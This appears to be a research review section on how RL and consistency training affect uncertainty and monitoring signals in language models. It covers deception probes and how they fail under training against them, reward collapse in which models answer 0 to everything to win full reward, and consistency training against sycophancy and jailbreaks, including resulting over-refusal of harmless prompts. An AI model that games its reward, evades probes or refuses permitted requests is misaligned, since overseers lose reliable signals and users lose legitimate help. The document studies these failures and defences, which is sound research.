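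Comparisons of probes before and after training can also depend on whether the researcher keeps one probe fixed or refits it each time. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, without changing its weights. On rival trials, probes refitted for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000, so most of the apparent change came from the refitting. For one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, though both were perfect on held-out ally trials.

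A fixed probe can also mislead. When Jayabahu moved fixed probes to a version of the game in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) notes that when training penalises a probe's output, a fixed probe's scores can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues. Reporting results from both fixed and refitted probes makes it easier to tell a change in the activations from a change in the probe.

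The recovery to 1.000 is limited evidence. The mixed probe was fitted on about twice as many examples as the ally-only probe, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. The prompt in the main game states the bit, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt rather than something the model worked out. The version where the model must infer the bit partly addresses this. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the bit was unreadable through layer 16 and fully readable by layer 24, which is hard to explain by copying. But no model in that version both deceived rivals reliably and told allies the truth. Jayabahu also did not reproduce the failures that Taufeeque and colleagues reported, so aliasing is only a possible cause of those failures.

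To fit a probe on mixed cases, a developer needs labelled examples of the model giving false answers in the situations of interest. A developer who has not yet caught the model doing this may have none.

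## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreement among its own answers, or for confidence?

Ordinary post-training changes uncertainty signals as a side effect. Some developers instead use a signal as the entire reward, usually because they have many questions without known answers. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to give answers that match its other answers to the same question, or that it gave with high confidence. This use of a signal is the most direct test of whether it can survive training.

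*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares the main rewards of this kind. In the formulas below, T is the number of tokens in an answer, yₜ is the token at position t, and pₜ is the model's probability distribution for that token. H is the entropy, and U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common one among N samples, otherwise 0 |
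| Token entropy | −(1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ) |
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ) |
| Sequence probability | Πₜ pₜ(yₜ) |
| Trajectory-level entropy | (1/T) Σₜ ln pₜ(yₜ) |

The majority-vote reward depends only on the final answers. On the Gobbo question, the seven samples that name Shylock would each get a reward of 1, and the other three would get 0. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses this reward, and a later variant adds a second vote on a reworded question. The other four rewards measure how concentrated the model's token probabilities are, so they also work for long answers that a program can't easily compare. The token entropy and self-certainty rewards are both higher when the distribution is more peaked. The entropy reward can't exceed 0, but self-certainty has no upper limit because it keeps growing as the unlikely tokens become less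 likely.

### Why the policy settles on its first preference

With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy for a fixed reward multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy, which is at first the starting model, by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. With a majority-vote reward, this factor is e^(1/β) for responses that reach the majority answer and 1 for all others. If the majority answer had probability p, its new probability is

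p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of all the other answers together. Dividing p′ by 1 − p′ gives

p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

so the step multiplies the odds by e^(1/β). He and colleagues then take the new policy as the reference, hold another vote and repeat. After k steps the odds have grown by a factor of e^(k/β), and p approaches 1. Nothing in this calculation depends on whether the majority answer is right.

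Their theorem states that the policy converges to its initial majority answer. It assumes that every vote has the same winner, which is plausible if the developer draws many samples and one answer has a clear lead. It also assumes that real training keeps raising p, even though real training makes a single gradient update where the derivation takes a full step. Ever smaller increases could still leave p short of 1, so the proof in the appendix assumes that each update covers at least some minimum fraction of the full step.

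If the KL penalty always refers to the starting model, rather than to a moving reference, the odds grow by a factor of e^(1/β) once and then stop. This gives little protection in practice, because developers often set β very low. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.001, at which a single full step multiplies the odds by e^1000.

A slower example with β = 1 shows what happens to the signal. Suppose a model gives the right answer to one question with probability 0.9 and a wrong answer to another with probability 0.6. Five steps multiply the odds of both answers by e⁵, or about 148.

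| | Right majority answer | Wrong majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Probability after five steps | 0.9993 | 0.9955 |
| Chance of any dissent in ten samples, before | 65% | 99% |
| Chance of any dissent in ten samples, after | 0.7% | 4.4% |

The ranking survives in theory, because the odds of the right answer to the first question remain six times those of the wrong answer to the second, but ten samples are now too few to show it. If half of a test set looked like the first question and half like the second, the share of ten samples giving the preferred answer would have an AUROC of 0.95 before training and 0.52 after. A developer would need about 224 samples to see, on average, one dissenting answer to the second question. Even then, 37% of questions like the second would have no dissenting answers, and 15% of questions like the first would have at least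 one.

He and colleagues measured this convergence by training on each of four mathematics problems separately and drawing 1,024 samples at each step. The majority answer's share of the samples started between 6.6% and 15.1%, a very weak preference, and rose to between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps. The majority answer did not change on any of the problems.

In theory, majority-vote training converges to a policy that keeps the original proportions among the responses that reach the majority answer. The model could therefore still vary its reasoning and phrasing, and token entropy might hold information that agreement no longer does. In practice, majority-vote training lowered token entropy faster than training on known answers did.

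Training on these rewards can raise accuracy and weaken the uncertainty signal for the same reason, which is that the model gives its preferred answer more often. Suppose a model prefers the right answer on 70 of 100 questions and gives it with probability 0.6. On the other 30, it gives a wrong answer with probability 0.4 and the right one with probability 0.2. A single answer is then right 48% of the time. If training makes the model always give its preferred answer, accuracy rises to 70%, but agreement no longer differs between the two groups of questions. A majority vote over many samples from the model before this training would also be right about 70% of the time and would preserve that difference, but the trained model needs only one sample per question.

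### Early gains, then collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with rewards based on majority vote and once with rewards based on known answers. On three sets of competition problems, the majority-vote model at first matched or beat the model trained with known answers. With further training, agreement among the majority-vote model's answers kept rising while its accuracy fell. Reward accuracy, the share of rewards that match those based on known answers, also fell.

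The team varied the sampling temperature, mini-batch size, KL penalty and number of samples across five rewards. Training eventually degraded under nearly every setting. Combining the most stable choices delayed the collapse until about step 1,000, or four passes through the data.

The rewards also failed in different ways. Sequence probability led to very short answers, because each added token lowers the product. Four tokens with a probability of 0.9 each score 0.66, while 40 such tokens score 0.015. Both entropy rewards led to repetitive text, because predictable tokens lower the average entropy. The four-token Gobbo answer described earlier had an average token entropy of 0.23, mostly from the choice between Shylock and Antonio. Adding 40 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.01 each would lower the average to 0.03 without making the model more certain about that choice. After such training,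 low average entropy may mean only that the model is repeating itself.

Majority voting and self-certainty degraded more slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data. But self-certainty collapsed in every setting that Rahman and colleagues tried. They used one standard configuration on other models and datasets, whereas He and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each reward, so the order in which these rewards fail probably depends on the set-up.

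To see whether the early gains come from correcting errors, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using the trajectory-level entropy reward. They checked the model's default answer, which is the one it gives when it always picks the most likely next token. In 22 of the 25 runs, that answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident in it. Two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. In the two runs where the answer became right, the sample with the highest reward, meaning the most confident one, was usually correct already, even though the default answer was not.

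Those runs fit the theorem, but the collapse on the full dataset does not. If the majority answers never changed, accuracy on the training problems would settle at the initial accuracy of a majority vote, which is usually higher than the accuracy of a single answer. But reward accuracy fell below 1% in some of the runs, so the model must have abandoned correct majority answers, which the theorem assumes does not happen.

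In an extreme case, Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with a majority-vote reward. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846 the model was giving the final answer 0 to unrelated problems, and because all its samples agreed, each earned the full reward. On a problem about how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water, its reasoning reached the correct 68.4 grams before it wrote 0 as the final answer. Its reasoning also contained the correct expression on a problem about the maximum speed of a wheel.

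Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, had warned of this shortcut a year earlier. Agreement among final answers was useless in that model, but a reader, or a program that compared the reasoning with the final answer, could still have caught the errors from the text.

A model can also stop improving without a visible breakdown. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and tracked the share of samples that gave the majority answer. This share rose much faster with majority-vote rewards than with rewards based on known answers. With majority-vote rewards, it soon reached its upper limit, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125. In their main results, TTRL raised the base model's accuracy on these problems from 7.5% to 22.1%. If the samples agreed almost completely by then, nearly four in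 five majority answers were wrong.

### Why collapse takes many problems

The number of training problems strongly affects whether the model collapses. He et al. trained the same model for 600 steps on subsets of DAPO-17k ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems. Accuracy stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer, but reward and accuracy diverged with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs on 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512. They suggest that the model learns a few problems as isolated facts, while a large set forces changes that affect everything it does.

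Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more specific explanation, based on the parameters that problems share. Suppose each problem has two possible answers, "+" and "−". Let zᵢ be the log-odds that the model answers "+" to problem i, and let

zᵢ = uᵢ + λ·v

Here uᵢ belongs to one problem, v affects all of them, and λ sets how strongly. In a language model, v might be a preference for a certain number or answer format. If p is the probability of "+" and the developer draws three samples per vote, the average push on a problem is

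F(z) = p·(1 − p)·(2p − 1)

This is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so each problem moves further towards the answer it already prefers. With N problems and a learning rate η, the log-odds change at the rate

(η/N)·F(zᵢ) + η·λ²·⟨F⟩

where ⟨F⟩ is the average push over all problems. Because training has to divide its updates among the problems, the first term shrinks as N grows. The second does not, because every update also moves the shared parameter.

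If half of the problems lean towards "+" and half towards "−", the shared pushes cancel out. But sampling noise creates a small imbalance, and this imbalance grows as long as the model is undecided on most problems, meaning that p lies between about 0.21 and 0.79. Once the model has made up its mind on each problem, the imbalance shrinks. With more problems, the model takes longer to make up its mind, which gives the imbalance more time to grow. Collapse happens if it becomes large enough to reverse the answers on one side, and this requires roughly

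N = ln(1/δ) / (λ²·ln[F*/F(a)])

problems. In this formula δ is the size of the initial imbalance, a is the initial log-odds of the preferred answer, and F* is the largest value of F, about 0.096.

For a model that starts with 62% confidence on each problem, with λ = 0.1, F(a) is 0.058 and the logarithm in the denominator is 0.51. Ding estimates the numerator from simulations as 2.64, which gives a threshold of 514 problems, close to the 536 in the simulations for this case. Below the threshold, accuracy stayed near its initial 80%. Well above it, the model gave the same answer to every problem, so its reward was almost perfect but its accuracy fell to 50%. The threshold is similar to the range that He and colleagues found, but this is a coincidence because Ding chose λ freely.

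This kind of collapse harms the signal more than sharpening does. If the model sharpens on each problem separately, the order of the odds survives, and a very large number of samples could recover it. More samples don't help once a shared parameter dominates, because the model then becomes unanimous on answers that were not originally its most likely, and its final confidence has little to do with the information it originally had about each problem.

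Ding also tested the idea on a small Transformer that had to say whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. A version designed to prevent a shared push towards one answer never collapsed. When Ding added a shared parameter back, collapse returned, and it became more common as the parameter's influence grew. This is good evidence that shared parameters can cause collapse. The theory was less good at predicting which runs would collapse. Its predictions from the initial network were right in 71% of cases, no more often than if it had always predicted collapse. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

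The theory also suggests a remedy, which is to reward the model for giving varied answers across a batch of different problems. The bonus has the form

β·H(p̄)

where p̄ is the average probability of "+" over the batch and β is now the weight of the bonus. It resists a general drift towards one answer while leaving the model free to become certain on each problem. In the simulations, a weight above one half prevented collapse and preserved accuracy. In the Transformer, it stopped the model from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance. The model instead learned some arbitrary rule that produced equal numbers of "+" and "−". A developer who monitored only the variety of answers would have missed this failure.

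### When these rewards help

There is good evidence that the early gains are real. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced RENT, a method that uses token entropy as its only reward. They compared it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with other rewards, including a format reward, which gives credit only for writing the answer in the required form, and a random reward, which is decided by a coin toss. They used five tests, four in mathematics and one, GPQA, made up of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

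| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 90.6% | 76.2% | 42.3% | 11.0% | 31.1% | 50.2% |
| Format only | 91.3% | 77.4% | 45.8% | 15.6% | 33.8% | 52.8% |
| Random | 91.0% | 77.4% | 45.9% | 15.6% | 34.2% | 52.8% |
| Majority vote | 93.3% | 82.2% | 52.1% | 17.2% | 34.6% | 55.9% |
| Self-certainty | 92.9% | 78.3% | 52.5% | 20.0% | 33.7% | 55.5% |
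| Token entropy (RENT) | 91.1% | 82.3% | 51.8% | 27.0% | 36.5% | 57.7% |

About a third of RENT's average gain also appears with format-only or random rewards, which contain no information about the answers. The remaining gain suggests that confidence helps select better reasoning. RENT's lead over the majority vote comes mostly from AIME, which has only 30 problems.

On every test except GSM8K, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained the model on the same questions they used to evaluate it, but without the answers. This is legitimate if the goal is to do well on a particular set of questions, but the results are weaker evidence of performance on new ones. On GSM8K, where they used separate training and test questions, RENT beat the format reward on three of six models and fell slightly behind on the other three. The only large gain was for Mistral-7B, from 39.3% to 49.2%.

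The small test sets may also explain why RENT did not collapse. AIME has 30 problems and AMC has 83, well within the range that He and colleagues found to be stable. They obtained similar results when they trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 with majority-vote rewards. Accuracy improved on those problems and on AIME 2024, then held steady. When they used the same reward on DAPO-17k, accuracy rose and then fell, as usual.

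Success also depends on whether confidence tracks correctness before training begins. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were underconfident in their chain-of-thought answers on GSM8K, so sharpening can help a lot there with little risk. When a model's most frequent answer is a common misconception, the same training makes the model certain of it.

He et al. tested an unfavourable case by training a model on 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was right, and agreement was still climbing towards its maximum. Yet the model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved, so training can help on other problems even while it entrenches errors on the problems it uses. In another experiment, they trained on single problems that the model mostly got wrong, and its answers to two unrelated problems changed from wrong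 to right. That result is weaker than it looks, because the model had also come to answer those two problems correctly in earlier runs that trained on them directly, which shows they were already cases where sharpening helps.

Some models can be trained on these rewards much longer than others before they fail. In tests by He and colleagues, reward accuracy fell to near zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but stayed above 80% for a model of the same size that had first been trained on a stronger model's reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, and a version with supervised fine-tuning lasted longer. The team proposes using the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1% as a low-compute test of how much a model would gain from training on known answers. Across seven models, later collapse was associated with larger gains. Computing reward accuracy as they define it requires known answers,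 although they describe the test as not needing any.

Further training beforehand can also make majority-vote rewards work on a model they would otherwise harm. Rahman and colleagues found that these rewards worked on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had seen a large amount of mathematical text, but made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct worse. They then continued pre-training the base version of that Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematics and fine-tuned it on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. After this, the same reward produced clear gains. Fine-tuning on final solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect. Success seems to depend on whether a model's reasoning supports its answers rather than on how varied its responses are, because the Llama models gave more varied responses than the Qwen models and still did worse.

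### Changing the reward

Several groups have tried to keep the benefits of agreement while making it harder to exploit. Zhang and colleagues look at the reasoning as well as the final answer. At each step, they measure how likely the model is to give each of its sampled answers. An answer earns a high reward if the model favoured it through most of the reasoning and settled on it early. In tests on models not yet trained this way, correct answers showed this pattern more often than wrong ones. After this training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 51.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 51.8% after training on known answers.

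The reward has the same weakness as a majority vote, though. If every sample answers 0, there is only one candidate answer, so every reasoning step favours it and the consistency score is perfect. Zhang and colleagues add a bonus for less predictable reasoning to keep the answers varied. It is unclear whether this is enough in a long training run.

Yang and colleagues give less weight to questions that produce very few distinct answers across samples, so that the model learns less where it may have settled too early. They also use a vote that takes the model's confidence into account. On Qwen2.5-7B, the two changes raised average accuracy over three tests from 51.6% to between 53% and 54%. Reducing the weight slows the model's convergence on an answer but does not identify which settled answers are wrong.

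Another approach is to reward a model based on its own check of its work. He and colleagues used a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote an expression and then, in response to a second prompt, judged whether it was correct. That judgement, which resembles the P(True) signal, became the reward. At around step 200, reward accuracy dropped as the model found ways to get wrong answers past its own check. Reward accuracy then recovered, while true accuracy continued to rise. An instruction-tuned model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

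The game suits this method because checking a sum is much easier than finding one. Checking a factual answer is often not much easier than producing it. A model that wrongly believes Launcelot Gobbo serves Antonio will probably approve that answer when asked to check it, so a reward based on its approval would strengthen the error. Running code or checking a formal proof avoids the problem, because the result does not depend on what the model believes.

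### What remains of the signal

The studies cited here measure whether this kind of training improves the model's answers, but none reports the AUROC of agreement or confidence before and after training. Better answers don't show that these signals can still identify errors. In the 100-question example, accuracy rises by 22 points while agreement loses all its ability to do so.

Prabhudesai and colleagues come close to addressing the question. They show that confidence and accuracy rose together during training and conclude that the two are strongly correlated. But this correlation is over time, and it would look the same if the model became equally confident in its right and wrong answers. They also compared confidence with accuracy across answers, but only before training. Confidence near the end of a response was a better guide to accuracy than confidence in the tokens of the final answer,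 which was a poor one.

Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's confidence scores rose steadily as it trained on AMC problems, then levelled off after about 100 steps. A threshold set before training to flag doubtful answers would therefore have missed more and more of them. To correct for the rise, Yang and colleagues shift older scores to match newer ones. This makes scores from different stages of training comparable, but it can't restore a difference between right and wrong answers that training has removed.

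In two of the reported runs, agreement stopped being a useful signal of correctness, at least on the problems in question. If a model answers 0 every time, agreement is the same for every problem and its AUROC is 0.5. On the 32 problems with wrong majority answers, a user who trusted near-unanimous answers would have been wrong every time. Both results come from the end of training. The early phase matters more in practice because a sensible developer would stop there, but this work includes no direct measurements from that phase. The derivation suggests that ten-sample agreement could already be failing by then, while accuracy is still rising.

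Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that researchers should evaluate feedback quality separately from model ability, because feedback that relies less on independent evidence is more prone to miscalibration and correlated errors. For these rewards, that would mean saving the model at several points during the early gains and testing each version on new questions with known answers. Comparing ten samples with several hundred would then show whether the ranking is gone or only too weak for ten samples to detect.

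## Does agreement across differently worded prompts hold up better?

Agreement across several wordings of a prompt is harder to achieve than agreement among repeated samples of one prompt, so it might be safer to train on. The idea comes from consistency regularisation, which trains a model to respond the same way when its input changes in ways that should not matter. Computer vision researchers, for example, train networks to treat an image and a rotated copy alike. For a language model, the change may be a paraphrase, a hint about which answer the user prefers, or a jailbreak wrapper, which is text added to make the model comply with a request it would normally refuse.

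Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, use a general form of the objective, which training tries to minimise:

E[ d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) ) ]

Here x is the question, τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it, f is whatever should stay the same (such as the model's answer or its activations), and d measures the difference. The formula does not include the correct answer.

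### Free and anchored agreement

Developers use this objective in two ways. With free agreement, they reward the model for giving the same answer to all the different prompts, whatever that answer is. With anchored agreement, they record the model's answer to a clean prompt and then train the model to give that answer to the altered prompts.

The model answered the three wordings of the Gobbo question with Shylock, Shylock and Antonio. Suppose the developer also asks for the capital of Australia in three ways, and the model answers Sydney, Sydney and Melbourne, but never Canberra, the right answer.

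| | Gobbo's master | Capital of Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Shylock, Shylock, Antonio | Sydney, Sydney, Melbourne |
| Free agreement on the majority answer | Shylock every time | Sydney every time |
| Free agreement after collapse | 0 every time | 0 every time |
| Anchored to the first wording | Shylock every time | Sydney every time |
| Anchored to the third wording | Antonio every time | Melbourne every time |

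Before training, a monitor that flags conflicting answers would flag both questions, covering all four wrong answers. After any of these kinds of training, it would flag neither, although at least three of the six answers would still be wrong. Anchoring prevents a drift towards 0 because the developer fixes the target in advance, but it also copies any mistake the model makes on the clean prompt.

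### Letting two wordings grade each other

Co-Reward, since renamed Co-rewarding, is a free-agreement method for mathematics problems. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, had a second model reword each problem, then drew eight answers to each version. An answer to the original earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer to the reworded version, and the reverse holds for answers to the reworded version. (He and colleagues instead describe the reward as the sum of the two votes, which would let each wording grade itself as well.)

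*Co-RL* analyses a closely related set-up, in which two models label each other's answers. Its equations also roughly describe two wordings given to one model, if one ignores the parameters that the wordings share. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the right one under each wording. According to *Co-RL* (2026), they change at the rates

dp₁/dt = q(p₁)·φ(p₂)

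dp₂/dt = q(p₂)·φ(p₁)

where q is positive, and φ is positive if the other side's majority vote is more likely to be right than wrong. If both probabilities start above one half, both rise towards 1. If both start below it, both fall towards 0, just as they would if each wording were sharpening alone.

When the model favours different answers under two wordings, the equations imply that it will end up giving the more strongly favoured answer to both. If it answers Shylock with probability 0.8 under one wording and 0.4 under the other, it ends up answering Shylock to both. If the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6, it ends up answering Antonio to both. Cross-grading can therefore correct an error that only some wordings produce, provided the model favours the right answer more strongly under the others.

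Cross-grading made collapse less likely but did not rule it out. When Zhang and colleagues trained on MATH, a set of 7,500 problems, the rewards based on a plain majority vote, token entropy and self-certainty all led to collapse, while the cross-graded reward stayed stable throughout the reported run. On DAPO-14k, which has about 14,100 problems, the cross-graded reward collapsed too. Zhang and colleagues suggest the results differed because the MATH problems allow more varied rewording. The number of problems may also have contributed, given the earlier finding that larger training sets encourage collapse. Cross-grading does not discourage a model from answering 0 to everything, because that earns the full reward under both wordings.

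The accuracy gains were modest, and extra training data accounts for much of them. The figures below are averages across four mathematics tests after training on MATH.

| Reward | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote, original problems | 58.6% | 38.8% |
| Plain vote, original and reworded problems | 59.8% | 40.0% |
| Cross-graded | 60.3% | 40.9% |

More than half of the improvement appears as soon as the reworded problems join the training set, before the two versions grade each other.

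A second version of the method keeps the original wording and takes the majority answer from a slowly updated copy of the model. It stayed stable on both datasets. After training on DAPO-14k, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 64.1% on GSM8K with the plain vote, 75.9% with cross-graded wordings and 91.9% with the slowly updated copy. Separating the grader from the current model seems to improve stability more than rewording the question does.

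Training against known answers can make a system more consistent as well as more accurate. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) compared three rewards for a system that looks up documents before it answers: one for giving similar answers, one for accuracy, and one for both. The combined reward produced the most accurate and most consistent answers.

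### Training a model to ignore hints and jailbreaks

The main anchored method is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). Chua, Rees and colleagues introduced it in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) to stop models from rationalising whatever answer a prompt favours. They saved GPT-3.5-Turbo's reasoning and answer to a plain question, added a hint that the user favoured a randomly chosen option, and fine-tuned the model to give the saved response anyway. Because the hint is sometimes right, the model learns to ignore it rather than oppose it.

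They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when the prompt pushed it toward that option. For the "Are you sure?" and option-order tests, they instead measured how often the model changed its answer. They further fine-tuned a control model on its own responses to plain prompts.

| Source of bias | Before | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
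| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of the options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of eight biases not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The trained bias fell by 86% on new tasks, and the eight others fell by 37% on average, compared with 12% for the control. The transfer was uneven, with almost no improvement on option order, where the prompt contains no hint to ignore. Transfer also depended on variety in the training prompts. Chua and colleagues used 64 paraphrases of the hint, and with only one, the other biases fell by 20% on average. Accuracy on plain questions fell only slightly, from 62.9% before training to 61.5% after.

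At Google DeepMind, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied BCT to newer models and compared it with a method that works on activations. Activation consistency training (ACT) minimises

E[ ‖h(wrapped prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖² ]

where h and h₀ are the activations of the model in training and of the starting model. The average runs over all layers and over the tokens at the end of the prompt that both versions share. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

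| Measure | Before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists a user's wrong suggestion | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy on plain questions | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |
| Complies with harmful requests in ClearHarm | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Complies with harmful requests in WildguardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Answers harmless requests in XSTest | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Answers harmless requests in WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

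BCT nearly eliminated the jailbreaks in ClearHarm, but it also made the model refuse more than a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Those prompts deliberately resemble harmful ones, so the model would probably refuse a smaller share of harmless prompts in ordinary use. Gemini had little room to improve on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Gemma 3 27B gained more. Its resistance to sycophancy rose from 67.8% to 79.5% with BCT and 80.1% with ACT, and its accuracy on plain questions rose slightly.

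The jailbreak tests mixed familiar and new attacks without separate results for each, so they don't show how much of the protection carried over to new attacks. Gautam and colleagues provide better evidence of transfer. In Gemma 3 27B, BCT on jailbreaks also reduced sycophancy. In another test, training the model to ignore a series of facts that hinted at Hitler's identity also stopped it from adopting the identities of 43 other figures. But the choice of what to match mattered. BCT nearly eliminated the model's distress-like responses to repeated rejection, while three activation-based methods made them worse.

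Anchoring works well against jailbreaks partly because the developers know what the target response should be. Irpan and colleagues kept only training examples in which the model refused the clean version of the request, and they warn that the method could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. A developer can recognise a refusal without expert knowledge. To apply a similar filter to the question about Australia, the developer would need to know the capital.

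### Do consistent forecasts become more accurate?

Forecasting is a useful test because the outcome is unknown when the model answers, but logic still limits which forecasts can be right together. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested ten such rules. A paraphrase should get the same probability as the original question, for example, and the probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1. One of their measures is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives probability a to an event and b to its negation, this is

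−2·ln( √(a·(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)·b) )

The result is 0 when a and b add up to 1, and about 0.01 when they are 0.5 and 0.6.

Forecasters with fewer violations tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation for all ten rules combined ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. But stronger models may be better at both, so Paleka and colleagues also tried making one forecaster, GPT-4o mini, more consistent. Without changing its weights, they adjusted its forecasts on related questions to remove the trader's profit. Violations of the targeted rule fell, but neither accuracy nor consistency on other rules reliably improved.

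A forecaster can satisfy several consistency rules without any information about the events. If it gives every event a probability of 50%, it passes the paraphrase and negation checks perfectly, and its Brier score is 0.25. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained for consistency could exploit this.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, 2026) show that consistency and accuracy can improve together when training also uses actual outcomes. They trained a smaller model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts, given its written reasoning and its forecasts for logically related questions. The training loss gave roughly equal weight to the Brier score, violations of logical consistency, and distance from the original forecasts.

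| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of "must add up to 1" rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reviser | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained model asked to reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every violation improved accuracy less than the two that left some. Without the written reasoning, the trained reviser's improvement in Brier score shrank to 2.7%, so most of the gain came from information in the reasoning that the probabilities did not contain.

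Moving forecasts to the nearest consistent set can't increase their total squared distance from the true probabilities, because the true probabilities satisfy the rules and the rules are of a suitable kind. It can still make a single forecast worse. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a 40% forecast that a candidate wins by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% forecast that the same candidate wins by at least 5%. The adjustment sets both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and is now wrong, although the total squared error falls from 0.040 to 0.025. The guarantee depends on staying as close as possible to the original forecasts. A reward for consistency alone doesn't require this, so the forecaster could move everything to 50%.

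### What the remaining disagreement can reveal

No published study appears to directly measure whether disagreement across differently worded prompts separates right from wrong answers before and after consistency training. The work on Co-rewarding, BCT and ACT measures accuracy, stability or resistance to particular prompts. But results from two experiments on medical models limit what the answer could be.

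*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a model on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, both to keep its answers the same when questions were reworded and to match known answers. On 158 test questions, the number of answers that changed under rewording fell from 23 to 7, while the number of wrong answers rose from 25 to 28. A monitor that flags changed answers could therefore catch at most 92% of the errors before training and at most 25% afterward. The true figures may be lower because some of the changed answers may be on questions the model originally answered correctly.

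In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) also trained a model with known answers, then tested it on 861 questions about X-rays from a different hospital. Here the signal may have improved. The share of answers that changed under rewording fell from 74% to 13%, and accuracy rose from 78.7% to 91.4%. Before training, changed answers were so common that flagging them as errors could not have had an AUROC above 0.67. Afterward, 114 answers changed and about 74 were wrong. The paper does not report how many were both, so the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.97.

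Consistency training can reduce disagreement in two ways, which affect a monitor differently. For a yes-or-no question, the model's margin is the difference between its scores for the two answers. Rewording changes the answer if it shifts the margin past zero. In the experiment with 158 questions, the average difference in margin between wordings fell from 1.63 to 0.33. An answer with a margin of 1.0, or 73% confidence, could easily change under a shift of 1.63 but not under one of 0.33, so rewording no longer reveals that the model is unsure.

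The entropy of a single answer can still flag an unreliable one, because for a yes-or-no question entropy depends only on the margin between yes and no. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that after training, entropy identified wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.862 and answers that would change under rewording with an AUROC of 0.823. Since entropy predicts both, errors and changed answers probably overlap, but this is only indirect evidence. The result may also depend on training with known answers. Rewarding agreement without them can instead reduce disagreement by widening the margins of right and wrong answers alike, which would make entropy a weaker signal too.

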